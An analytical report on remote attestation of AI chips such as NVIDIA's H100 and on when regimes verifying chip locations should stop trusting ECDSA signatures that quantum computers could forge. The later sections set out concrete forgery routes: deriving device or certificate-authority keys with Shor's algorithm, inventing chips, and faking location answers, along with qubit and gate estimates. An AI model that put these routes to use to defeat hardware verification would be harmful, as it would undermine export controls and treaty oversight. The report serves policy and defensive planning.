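# When to stop trusting AI chip signatures that a quantum computer could forge: on a fixed date or on a demonstrated capability

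## How an AI chip proves its identity and how the proof could be forged

Some AI chips can prove to a distant computer which chip they are and what firmware they run. The proof is an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity and state that the chip signs with its own private key. A government could use attestations instead of sending inspectors to find out where powerful chips are, either to enforce export controls or to check compliance with a treaty. The signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, and ordinary computers cannot forge them in any practical length of time. A large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has publicly shown one that large, but companies and governments are trying to build one. Anyone who plans to rely on the signatures for years therefore has to decide when to stop trusting them.

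Suppose an export-control agency sends a weekly challenge over the internet to an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor for AI work, in a server hall in Johor, Malaysia. The chip returns a signed answer, and the agency records the chip as present. Under a *fixed-date rule*, the agency announces today that it will stop accepting the answer as proof from, say, 1 January 2034. Under a *capability trigger*, the agency keeps accepting the answer until it observes a sign, specified in advance, that somebody can forge it. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that sets either rule for AI chips, so the case for either has to be inferred from related evidence: engineering estimates, expert surveys, the history of codebreaking, and older signature schemes that people had to retire.

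### The check, step by step

A digital signature needs two keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to an identity, in this case that of one particular chip.

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its processors prove their identity. The fullest public account for the H100 comes from outside the company, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues. They extracted the certificates and reports by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. According to the paper, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable device key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At start-up the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (hashes, or short fingerprints, of the code) to derive a second key pair, the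 attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which in turn signs the reports that leave the chip. Anyone who had the device key could therefore certify an attestation key of their own and use it to sign forged reports.

The verifier, the program that does the checking, starts with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the procedure for the switch tray of a GB200 rack, the hardware that links the rack's GPUs. The nonce there is 256 bits long, and the responding part signs it together with its measurements. Because the nonce is new, a recording of an earlier answer will not pass the check. The GPU check also uses a nonce, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a nonce mismatch as one reason verification of a report can fail.

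A valid signature shows only which key made it, so the verifier also uses a chain of certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which belong to the authority that provisions the chips, the authority for the chip model, and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because somebody may have tampered with the driver. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. After these checks, it requests the report, checks the report's signature, and compares up to 64 measurements with approved values that it fetches from NVIDIA, and the chip fails if any measurement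 doesn't match.

In the researchers' set-up, the verifier ran inside the customer's own virtual machine, so an agency in another country could not use it. Intel (2026), however, offers remote attestation of NVIDIA's H100 and B200 processors as a service. At a June 2026 conference, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, described extending the scheme to whole Vera Rubin racks, with dozens of GPUs attesting as a unit.

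Whether a quantum computer is a threat depends on the signature scheme. NVIDIA's page on the switch tray lists five attesting components and gives ECDSA P-384, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm on a standard 384-bit curve, as the only signature algorithm for each. The GPU is not on the list, and although it probably uses the same scheme, the list alone does not establish that.

### What a regime would do with the answer

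A chip can prove that it is genuine without proving where it is. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the usual way to check location in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on a US congressional bill that would require such checks. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so if a landmark in Johor receives a reply within 17 milliseconds of sending its signal, the reply did not come from Shenzhen.

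The timing measures the distance to whoever signed. The signature links that distance to the H100 on the agency's list, rather than to another computer nearby, only if no second party holds the key.

Treaty verification depends on the same key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose first locating AI chips, for instance by inspection or by monitoring the factories, and then tracking them with either cameras and inspectors or remote location checks on the chips themselves. They consider protecting the chip's private key the main security issue for remote checks, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. They also assume the adversary is a well-resourced state, and states are plausible early owners of a large quantum computer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough against such states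 even without a quantum computer.

### What Shor's algorithm does to the signature

ECDSA works with points on a curve that can be added together, and everyone agrees on a starting point G. Repeatedly adding G gives n different points before returning to the start, where n is roughly 2 to the power 384. The private key is a secret whole number d below n. The public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G.

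To sign a message with hash z, the signer picks a fresh random number k, takes the horizontal coordinate of the point kG as r, and computes s = (z + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo n. The pair (r, s) is the signature. The verifier computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and accepts the signature if the point's horizontal coordinate is r. A valid signature passes because this point equals kG, which the verifier can compute without knowing d or k.

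The only long-term secret is d. Computing Q from d is quick, but computing d from Q requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The best general method for an ordinary computer takes about √n, or 2^192, steps, which is more than any conceivable cluster could complete.

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves problems of this type in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the key length. Applied to the curve, it works on the sum aG + bQ for integers a and b. Because Q is dG, the sum equals (a + bd)G, so it stays the same whenever a goes up by d and b goes down by one, and the secret d is the spacing of this repeating pattern. An ordinary computer would have to search by trial and error for two pairs (a, b) that give the same point. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of a huge number of pairs, computes the sum for all of them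 in one pass, and then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the repetition detectable by measurement. The measurement yields two numbers u and v that, apart from rounding, satisfy v = du modulo n, so dividing v by u modulo n gives d. A laptop can check the result by computing dG and comparing it with Q, so a failed run only delays the attacker. Engineers have to estimate how large a quantum computer would be needed to break a 384-bit key.

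Shor's algorithm can compute a private key from the public key alone. Much of the work on chip security goes into stopping people from extracting the private key from the chip, with tamper-proof enclosures or fuses that only one circuit can read. These protections don't stop an attacker who uses Shor's algorithm, because the attacker never has to touch the chip. Public keys are also easy to get. The chip sends its own certificate, which contains its public key, to anyone who verifies it, and the certificates of the authorities above it are on a website that NVIDIA describes as publicly accessible.

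A forger who has the private key d can make a valid ECDSA signature, and no test on the signature itself can show whether the forger or the chip made it.

### One impersonated chip, or any number of invented ones

The damage from one successful run of a quantum computer depends on whose public key it is given. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) sets out the levels for the security module in the switch tray. The right-hand column below is inferred from that structure and assumes that the authorities' keys are also elliptic-curve keys.

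| Level | Key | What a forger who derived it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVIDIA's identity root | Create a whole false hierarchy beneath the root |
| 2 | Intermediate authority, kept at NVIDIA's headquarters | Create false provisioning facilities and, under them, false devices |
| 3 | Provisioning authority, several per manufacturing facility | Certify devices that the facility never made |
| 4 | Attestation key in one tray | Sign in the name of that tray |

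With a device key, the forger can impersonate one chip. This would suit a smuggler who has moved the H100 out of Johor and wants its weekly answer to keep coming from there. Each further chip needs another run of the quantum computer. Grunewald mentions shipments of 10,000 GPUs that go straight into data-centre racks. If each run took one day, an illustrative figure, one machine would need about 27 years to recover the keys for such a shipment. A single run on a certificate authority's key would let the forger write certificates for any number of chips, each with a fresh key and an unbroken chain to NVIDIA's root. If the device key and the authority's key are on the same curve, recovering either takes the same amount of computation.

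For the newer Vera Rubin switch tray, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* offers six authority certificates for download: one root, one at the level below, and four at the level below that. Anyone who wants to forge identities for many devices would target these few certificates.

A regime can limit the attack on the authorities by keeping its own list of every device's public key, made while the signatures were still sound. An invented chip then fails the check because its key is not on the list. A list of serial numbers would not be enough, since anyone who holds an authority's key can write any serial number into a new certificate. With the key list, the forger again needs a separate quantum computer run for each chip. The list does not protect an H100 whose own device key the forger has derived.

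### Keys that nobody can change

A website owner can replace an unsafe key the same day, but the H100's device key is stored in fuses, and the code that first uses it is in read-only memory. NVIDIA could replace its certificate authorities with ones that use a post-quantum signature scheme (one designed to resist quantum computers), such as ML-DSA, and certify the old device keys again. Verifiers would need new software and a new root, and the chip would still sign with its old key. Better firmware might derive a post-quantum attestation key from the fused secret, though nothing in NVIDIA's documentation suggests that it does. Even then, the chip would have to authenticate the new key with an elliptic-curve signature, which can be trusted only if it is made before anyone can forge one.

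Other parts differ in whether they accept customers' own certificates. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network adapter with a device certificate that the factory writes into protected memory, plus extra slots where customers can load their own certificate chains. An extra slot helps against quantum computers only if the adapter can also compute a different type of signature, and the page does not state whether it can. For the external security chips on NVIDIA's boards, NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) allows only attestation certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root.

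NVIDIA's public documents do not show any current AI chip that ships with post-quantum device keys. They list only P-384 for the GB200 switch tray. For some newer parts, including the NVLink6 switch chip and the ConnectX-9, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives the protocol but no signature algorithm, so those parts may or may not have post-quantum keys. Designs are further along than products. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a block of circuitry that chipmakers can build into their processors to hold keys and sign measurements. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, listed a quantum-resistant form of device identity among the features of version 2.0. Version 2.1, which Microsoft announced in October 2025 (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*), includes ML-DSA. Neither announcement names an AI chip on sale that uses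 either version. NVIDIA's documents do not cover accelerators from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which may be different.

None of this would help the H100 in Johor anyway. It will have its present device key for as long as it runs.

### Two rules and two ways to be wrong

Certificates already support a rough version of each rule, since they have an expiry date and the issuer can revoke them when something goes wrong. Neither is enough against a quantum forger, because someone who has derived an authority's private key can issue a certificate with any expiry date and no history of revocation. The verifier therefore has to enforce the rule itself, by rejecting every elliptic-curve attestation regardless of the certificate's contents. Under the fixed-date rule it starts doing so on a set day, and under the capability trigger it starts once the stated sign has appeared.

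T is the day somebody first has forging capability, meaning a quantum computer that can derive a P-384 private key from its public key, and D is the fixed date. If D falls before T, the agency rejects sound evidence for a period of T − D, and if D falls after T, it accepts evidence that somebody can fake for a period of D − T. A capability trigger avoids stopping too early unless the sign of capability is a false alarm. Otherwise the agency always stops too late, because it keeps trusting the signatures through the detection lag (the time between T and the day it learns of the capability) and then through the response time (the time it takes to stop relying on them). A fixed date has a response time too, but everyone can make the necessary changes before D.

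Distrusting a good chip too early and trusting a chip too long harm different people. If the agency stops trusting a good chip too early, the operator in Johor has done nothing wrong but can no longer prove it remotely, even though the chip computes as well as before. The agency then has to send an inspector or accept that it knows less, and in a treaty between rivals, one side may have refused to allow inspectors. This error is at least easy to notice, because everyone knows the day the proof stopped counting and the operator will complain.

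If the agency keeps trusting signatures after they can be forged, its records could show an H100 in Johor that is actually in Shenzhen, with a valid signature every week and nobody reporting the error. Signatures have one advantage over encrypted messages, which an adversary can store today and read once a quantum computer can break the encryption. An answer that the agency checked and logged before forgery became possible remains trustworthy, because nobody could have forged it at the time. To use that advantage, the agency has to know when forgery became possible. If the quantum computer's owner kept it secret, the agency will eventually learn that signatures can be forged but not when that began, and it will have to guess how many years of weekly answers to discard.

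## Mosca's inequality for keys that cannot be changed

An agency can't know when forging will become possible, but it can estimate the date and compare it with how long it needs the signatures to hold. The standard tool for this comparison comes from Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Waterloo. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), he argued that organisations have to replace vulnerable cryptography before a large quantum computer exists, and earlier still if they need long-term confidentiality.

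Mosca's inequality gives the margin. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to migrate to new cryptography, and z the number of years until somebody has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), a machine that breaks the public-key cryptography now in use. Preparation is already late if

x + y > z.

In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) call the three terms shelf-life time, migration time and quantum threat time. They warn that if the inequality holds, an organisation may be unable to protect its data for as long as the data matters.

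Mosca's inequality adds x to y because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital must keep its messages secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its encryption, and a CRQC arrives in 12. Messages sent before year 2 are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 12. But a message sent in year 4 should stay secret until year 14, and the eavesdropper can read it in year 12. Everything the hospital sends between year 2 and year 5 is exposed too soon, which is 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years of traffic.

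### Live answers and stored records

An attestation doesn't keep anything secret, so x needs a different meaning for signatures. The natural choice is how long someone must keep trusting a signature after the chip makes it.

That time is close to zero for the H100 in Johor and its weekly challenge. The verifier checks each answer on arrival, and the nonce would make answers recorded from 2027 onwards useless to a forger in 2034.

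Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about authentication in general in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. An authentication system is secure as long as its algorithms and keys are secure at the moment of the check. They say such systems may keep the old algorithms until a quantum computer that can break them is available, and operators will then have to disable those algorithms. This is in effect a capability trigger, but the passage doesn't explain how anyone would know that such a computer existed.

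NIST's timetable nevertheless uses fixed dates. The agency finalised the document in October 2026, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, it plans to disallow the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, so nobody may then use them to protect anything new under its standards. Sensitive federal systems must move sooner, by the end of 2030 for key establishment (the step that sets up encryption) and the end of 2031 for signatures, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The extra year for signatures fits Mosca's reasoning, since nobody can harvest a signature, but it may have other causes.

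Stored attestations, by contrast, can lose their value as evidence if their signatures later become forgeable. Suppose two rival states sign a treaty in January 2027, attest each other's chips, and keep the signed answers as a baseline inventory. In 2036 one accuses the other of having diverted 2,000 chips. It produces a file of 12,000 attestations from January 2027, while the accused state can now show only 10,000 chips. If nobody can forge the signatures, the file settles the dispute, because only the accused state's own chips could have signed it. If somebody can, the accuser may have made up the extra 2,000 attestations the week before, including their nonces and certificate dates. Even a genuine file stops being convincing, since the accused state can call it a forgery.

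So x here is nine years or more, depending on who has to be convinced. The accuser's own inspectors know whether their log is genuine, provided nobody has tampered with it, but a court or a third government can rely only on the signatures.

### Timestamps for stored records

The two states can protect the inventory with a hash. On the day of the count, they put the attestations, nonces, certificate chains and revocation checks into one file and compute its SHA-256 hash, a 32-byte fingerprint. Each side keeps a copy of the hash, and they publish it somewhere neither controls, such as in several newspapers. In 2036 anyone can hash the file they are shown and compare the result with the published hash. The accuser would need a different file with the same hash to add 2,000 chips undetected.

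Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker find an input with a given SHA-256 hash. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises in *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* that quantum computers do not significantly affect the security of SHA-256. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) collected published estimates of attack costs in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. By those estimates, a machine that could derive a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes would still need about 2^85 sequential steps to find such an input. At a million steps a second, that would take more than a trillion years. The 2^85 estimate is probably too low, because the usual formula for quantum search gives about 2^128 steps.

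The timestamp mustn't depend on an elliptic-curve signature. Some timestamping services sign the hash together with the time, and a forger who had derived the service's key could backdate that signature too. The states also have to publish the hash before forging becomes possible. They won't know when that is, so it's sensible to publish the hash on the day they make the record.

A published hash also prevents backdating, which doesn't require a quantum computer. Nothing in the published outline of NVIDIA's scheme suggests that the signed answer contains a trustworthy date. The owner of a genuine chip could have it sign an invented "2027" nonce in 2036 and claim that the chip had been in the baseline since 2027.

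A timestamp proves only that the file existed on a certain day. If somebody already had a secret quantum computer in January 2027, they could have added false entries to the inventory before anyone hashed it.

Forward-secure signature schemes are another way to protect old signatures, though they don't help the H100. In these schemes, signatures made before a private key is stolen stay trustworthy after the theft. *FROG* (2022) points out that most such schemes depend on the same kinds of mathematical problem that quantum computers can solve. It therefore proposes a scheme built on post-quantum signatures, but using it would require a chip that can compute them.

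### When migration means scrapping the chip

For the hospital, y is the time it takes to install new software. Nobody can replace the H100's device key, so y for that chip is its remaining service life.

The NIST draft covers the reverse case, devices that check signatures with code that nobody can update after manufacture. If such a device might still be in use when a CRQC arrives, Moody and colleagues want its designers to make it require quantum-resistant signatures from the start. NCSC similarly advises owners of long-lived trust anchors, the keys that verifiers accept without further proof, to think about forgery before a CRQC exists. The same reasoning applies to a device key in fuses, so the decision should be made when the device is designed or, failing that, when it is bought.

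*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) bases its estimates of y, the migration time, partly on the service life of embedded and industrial systems, which is 10 to 20 years or more. Operators probably retire AI chips sooner, but they decide when, and smugglers have a strong incentive to keep old chips running.

The problem is different for Bitcoin, whose owners can change their keys. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies the inequality to Bitcoin and Ethereum, replacing x with the delay before migration starts. A migration started in 2026 would finish around 2029 to 2031, well before even an optimistic CRQC date of 2035. In the simulations, migration finished too late only when it started around 2033 and a CRQC arrived early, so the study identifies governance as the main obstacle. Better governance cannot give the H100 a new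 key, so if x + y turns out too large, the regime can have the chip retired early or find another way to verify it.

### A chip sold at the end of 2026

If an H100 sold at the end of 2026 works for six years, its live checks have x = 0 and y = 6, so they remain reliable throughout its life only if nobody can forge P-384 signatures before the end of 2032.

Suppose the treaty also requires the chip's inventory record to remain usable for five years after the chip retires, perhaps to settle disputes about where it went. Then x = 5, y is still 6, and without a timestamp the signature has to stay unforgeable until the end of 2037. If a hash of the record is published on the day of the count, the record no longer depends on the signature staying unforgeable after that day. Live checks still depend on it for as long as they continue, because nobody can timestamp an answer before the verifier has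 asked the question.

A regime has to plan for the last chip of this kind as well as the first. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for assessing risk in wide-area networks, has a separate version of the inequality for authentication, which adds the required lifetime of an identity, trust anchor or signed artefact to the time it takes to migrate the hardware and everything that depends on it. For AI chips, this sum could easily count a chip's six-year life twice. One way to avoid that is to end the migration time when the maker stops selling chips with the old keys, and then add the life of the last one sold. If sales stop at the end of 2028, the last chip retires at the end of 2034.

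All of these sums still need a value for z, and nobody has one. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, objects that Mosca's inequality is "a binary rule on a point estimate". The obvious repair is to treat z as uncertain and ask for the probability

P(z < x + y).

The expert survey in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) put the chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Shaw fits two curves to that survey, one optimistic about quantum progress and one pessimistic. The last column below applies those curves to the chip.

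| Use of the signature | x | y | Must hold until | Chance that a CRQC comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live checks, chip sold at the end of 2026 | 0 | 6 | End of 2032 | 12–28% |
| Live checks, last chip sold at the end of 2028 | 0 | 8 | End of 2034 | 19–39% |
| Inventory record without a timestamp | 5 | 6 | End of 2037 | 33–54% |

These percentages are rough. Shaw describes the curves as an interpolation between two points and makes no claim about how quantum computers will arrive. Six and eight years both lie below the lower point. The experts answered in 2025, while the chip's six years start at the end of 2026, and counting one more year raises the first range to 15–33%. The difference between a live check and a stored record depends much less on these details, because it comes from the five extra years.

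If the percentages seem unreliable, a regime can try several values of z, as *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* does with 5, 10 and 15 years. Live checks on the 2026 chip fall one year short if z is 5 and have four years to spare if z is 10. The inventory record falls six years short if z is 5 and one year short if z is 10, and is safe only at the longest of the three values, 15.

Any fixed date also implies how much risk the people who set it accept. *GAUGE* (2026), a formal framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats migration as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches the evidence and chooses when to act. The best policy is to act once the probability of a CRQC passes some threshold, and if the arrival date is certain, this reduces to Mosca's inequality. On Shaw's curves, an agency that trusts live answers until the end of 2032 accepts a 12–28% chance that a CRQC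 exists before it stops. *GAUGE* considers NIST's 2035 boundary defensible for data that needs only short protection and too late for data that needs long protection. A single date for both live answers and unprotected inventory records would likewise be defensible for the answers but too late for the records.

The chance of a CRQC is also higher than the chance of harm. *A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat* (2026) multiplies the probability that the machine arrives in time by the probability that somebody exploits it before the defenders fix the problem. For the chip in Johor, somebody would have to use the machine to break its key, or the key of an authority above it, while the agency was still accepting the chip's answers.

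### What the inequality leaves open

Mosca's inequality shows whether an organisation is late in preparing, not when it should stop trusting signatures. If z is 5, then 0 + 6 > 5 and preparation is late, but every answer the chip gives to a live check until the end of 2031 is sound. Only the answers from 2032, its last year, are in doubt. An agency that stopped accepting answers today would lose five years of good evidence. It should instead arrange now for another way to check the chip in 2032. If recruiting inspectors and negotiating their access takes two years, that work has to begin by the end of 2029.

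The hospital's position is worse, because for some of its messages the harm is done as soon as an eavesdropper records them. This difference affects the choice between a fixed date and a capability trigger. Shaw reports a comparison by Baradziej of four ways to time a migration: Mosca's inequality, expected value, real options and risk prioritisation. Their recommendations conflict, which Baradziej attributes to how each method represents the arrival of a CRQC, which discount rate it uses, and whether it counts interception as a present harm. A real-options model puts a value on waiting, because a decision-maker who waits learns more. Baradziej objects that when the data is encrypted, waiting leaks what one is trying to protect. Live attestations leak nothing in the meantime, so for them waiting keeps its value. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for a capability trigger, but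 it works only if the agency can see the capability arrive. *What is quantum-safe security?*, a researcher's page at the University of Waterloo, warns that, depending on the adversary, the decisive advances may not become public until it is too late.

The inequality also doesn't specify whose machine z refers to. Surveys ask about the first CRQC anywhere, and Mosca and Piani's 2024 edition asks about one that can break RSA-2048, a different type of key, within 24 hours. An agency that checks chips in Johor cares about the first machine available to somebody who wants to fake those chips' answers. If an American company builds and announces the first CRQC, smugglers are no closer to forging anything, and a capability trigger would fire before they could. If the first machine belongs secretly to the state whose chips are under inspection, that state can start forging at once, and the trigger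 may not fire for years. A treaty between rivals has at least two values of z, one for each side's machine, and each side knows more about its own.

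## Calculations of the machine needed to forge a chip's signature

Engineers can calculate how large a quantum computer must be and how long it must run to forge a chip's signature, but nobody can calculate when one will be built. Engineers write out a circuit for Shor's algorithm, count its parts, and work out what hardware could run it without an error spoiling the result. Most do this for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, so an estimate for a chip's P-384 key has to start from the 256-bit figures and scale them up.

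### From a circuit to a machine

Nearly all the work in Shor's algorithm goes into computing aG + bQ for a huge number of pairs (a, b) at once. The circuit builds the sum by adding points one after another. If it used one bit of a or b at a time, a 256-bit key would take about 512 additions. Designers reduce this to 32 by using 16 bits at a time and looking up the matching point in a table of 65,536 points prepared by an ordinary computer. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, explains how to reduce it further to 28. The first addition needs only a lookup, because there is no earlier point to add to, and an ordinary computer can make up for leaving out the last three.

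The circuit's size is measured in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units, each built from many noisy physical qubits. A point has two coordinates of 256 bits each, so storing one the obvious way takes 512 logical qubits. Adding two points involves a division, which requires more qubits for its intermediate steps, and recent designs use between 800 and 1,500 logical qubits in total.

The length of the computation is measured in Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. On an error-corrected machine, a Toffoli gate takes far more resources than most other gates because it uses up quantum states that the machine has to prepare separately. In the faster of Schrottenloher's two designs, one addition takes about 1.9 million Toffolis and its table lookups another 200,000, so 28 additions with their lookups take about 58 million.

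Multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates gives roughly the number of chances for an error. For 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates, that is about 100 billion, so a logical qubit must fail much less often than once in 100 billion steps. The estimates typically assume physical qubits that fail about once in 1,000 operations. The surface code, the best-understood error-correcting code, achieves the lower failure rate by spreading each logical qubit over a grid of physical ones and checking the grid for errors about a million times a second.

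The best-known calculation is in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google. They describe two circuits, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They assume that each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds, 10 for the control system to react to a measurement and 5 for overhead. The gates would then take about 23 minutes in the first circuit and 18 in the second. They calculate that the machine needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or around 400 for each logical qubit.

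### How the estimates fell

In 2017 Roetteler and colleagues estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take 2,330 logical qubits. The consultant Marin Ivezic uses that figure as the baseline in *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026). In 2022 Webber and colleagues estimated that a one-hour attack would take 317 million physical qubits. In 2023 Litinski described a circuit with about 200 million Toffoli gates that would need about 9 million physical qubits on photonic hardware. Another 2023 design needed only 126,133 physical qubits and 9 hours, but it relied on "cat" qubits, an unusual type in which one of the two kinds of quantum error is very rare.

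Google's estimate is therefore more than 600 times smaller than the 2022 estimate, and its attack is faster. Google kept its circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof of their size. In June, Schrottenloher published open circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. These are good independent support for Google's logical figures, but they don't test the conversion into physical qubits.

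Several more designs have appeared since. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of qubits to 835 by measuring and reusing part of the memory that would otherwise hold a redundant number. Häner and colleagues reduced the number of Toffoli gates to 39 million. The latest design, from 25 November, splits the attack into 102 short runs and uses an ordinary computer to assemble the key from the results (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*).

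The last column below applies Google's 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate to every design so that their times can be compared. These times are not predictions, because some of the designs are for other hardware.

| Design for a 256-bit curve, 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffolis per run | Runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevignard and colleagues, February | 1,193 | 542 billion | 22 | 5.7 years |
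| Babbush and colleagues, March | 1,200 | 90 million | 1 | 23 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, March | 1,450 | 70 million | 1 | 18 minutes |
| Schrottenloher, June | about 1,460 | 58 million | 1 | 14 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues, July | 835 | 2 billion | 1 | 8 hours |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39 million | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Guang and colleagues, November | 1,246 | 12 million | 102 | 5 hours |

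The first row comes from *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026). Its circuit uses about half as many qubits as the best detailed design from 2020, but qubit count alone is a poor measure of how practical an attack is. With that circuit and Google's timing, an attacker would need almost the whole working life of an H100 to recover one 256-bit key.

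None of these reductions came from better hardware. The same is true of RSA, the other widely used type of public-key cryptography, where the estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit key fell from 20 million physical qubits in 2021 to one million in 2025. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of four to better circuits and the rest to a better plan for running them on the same kind of machine.

Improvements may also be getting easier to find. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public leaderboard where anyone can submit a circuit for one secp256k1 point addition, scored by the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates. Guang and colleagues report that submissions have lowered the score by 86%. Żarski and colleagues describe the progress as partly AI-assisted, and Guang's team directed AI coding agents to carry out the search and construct the circuits.

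### Scaling up to P-384

A 384-bit key is 1.5 times as long as a 256-bit one, and the number of qubits needed grows roughly in proportion. The number of Toffoli gates grows roughly with the cube of the length, because a longer key requires more additions and the number of gates in each addition grows with the square of the length, so the 384-bit key needs about 3.4 times as many.

A second adjustment is needed because arithmetic on secp256k1 uses remainders after division by a prime only about 4 billion below 2^256, which makes the remainders unusually easy to compute. Schrottenloher also gives a version for any prime, which takes 84 million Toffolis instead of 58 million. P-384's prime has a regular form too, so a circuit made for it might recover part of the difference, but the general version is the safer starting point. Some of Guang's savings would be lost because they depend on symmetries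 of secp256k1 that P-384 lacks.

The figures below are extrapolated in this way. The number of qubits for Luo's design comes directly from the paper's formula, 3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19 for an n-bit key.

| Design, scaled to P-384 | Logical qubits | Toffolis | Time at 15 µs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | about 2,200 | 280 million | 1.2 hours |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | about 1,800 | 360 million | 1.5 hours |
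| Luo and colleagues | 1,219 | 6 billion | 26 hours |

Babbush and colleagues show results only for keys of up to 256 bits. If the number of physical qubits also grows by half, their machine would need 750,000 for P-384, plus some more because a longer run requires stronger error correction. A million is probably a reasonable round estimate. The larger curve makes the attack harder by a small factor, and estimates for 256-bit curves have changed by more than that within a few years.

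A different figure for P-384, 1,494 logical qubits, has circulated as a result from Chevignard and colleagues, alongside 1,098 for the 256-bit curve P-256. But 1,098 is the figure for the 224-bit curve P-224. Chevignard and colleagues had swapped two numbers in their abstract. The corrected abstract gives 1,193 for P-256 and nothing for P-384, so a regime shouldn't rely on the 1,494 until somebody has checked it. Even if it is correct, it wouldn't change much. The number of gates in this design grows with about the fourth power of the key length, so with the same number of runs and the same timing, breaking one P-384 key would take nearly 30 years.

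### A slow machine is enough

Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers into fast-clock machines, which use superconducting, photonic or silicon qubits, and slow-clock machines, which use trapped ions or neutral atoms. Basic operations on the slow machines take about 100 to 1,000 times as long. This matters for Bitcoin because a thief hijacking a payment in transit has to derive the key before the network records the payment, which takes about 10 minutes on average.

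An attacker has years to derive the private key of the H100 in Johor, because the chip's device key never changes. If a fast quantum computer takes 1.2 hours to break P-384, one that is 100 to 1,000 times slower takes 5 to 50 days. The attacker only has to derive the key once and can then use it to answer every weekly challenge until the chip is retired. A 17-millisecond deadline for the answer doesn't help, because an ordinary computer with the key can sign almost instantly.

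An attacker with that much time can use a smaller machine. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a slow-clock machine would need about 2.5 million physical qubits just to prepare the states for its Toffoli gates fast enough to hijack a payment, substantially more than it needs to run the same algorithm slowly. In the same week as the Google estimate, the Californian company Oratomic lowered the smallest published figure for breaking public-key cryptography to 10,000 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Oratomic's design uses neutral atoms, so it is a slow-clock machine. That would make it too slow to hijack Bitcoin payments, but not to forge a chip's signature.

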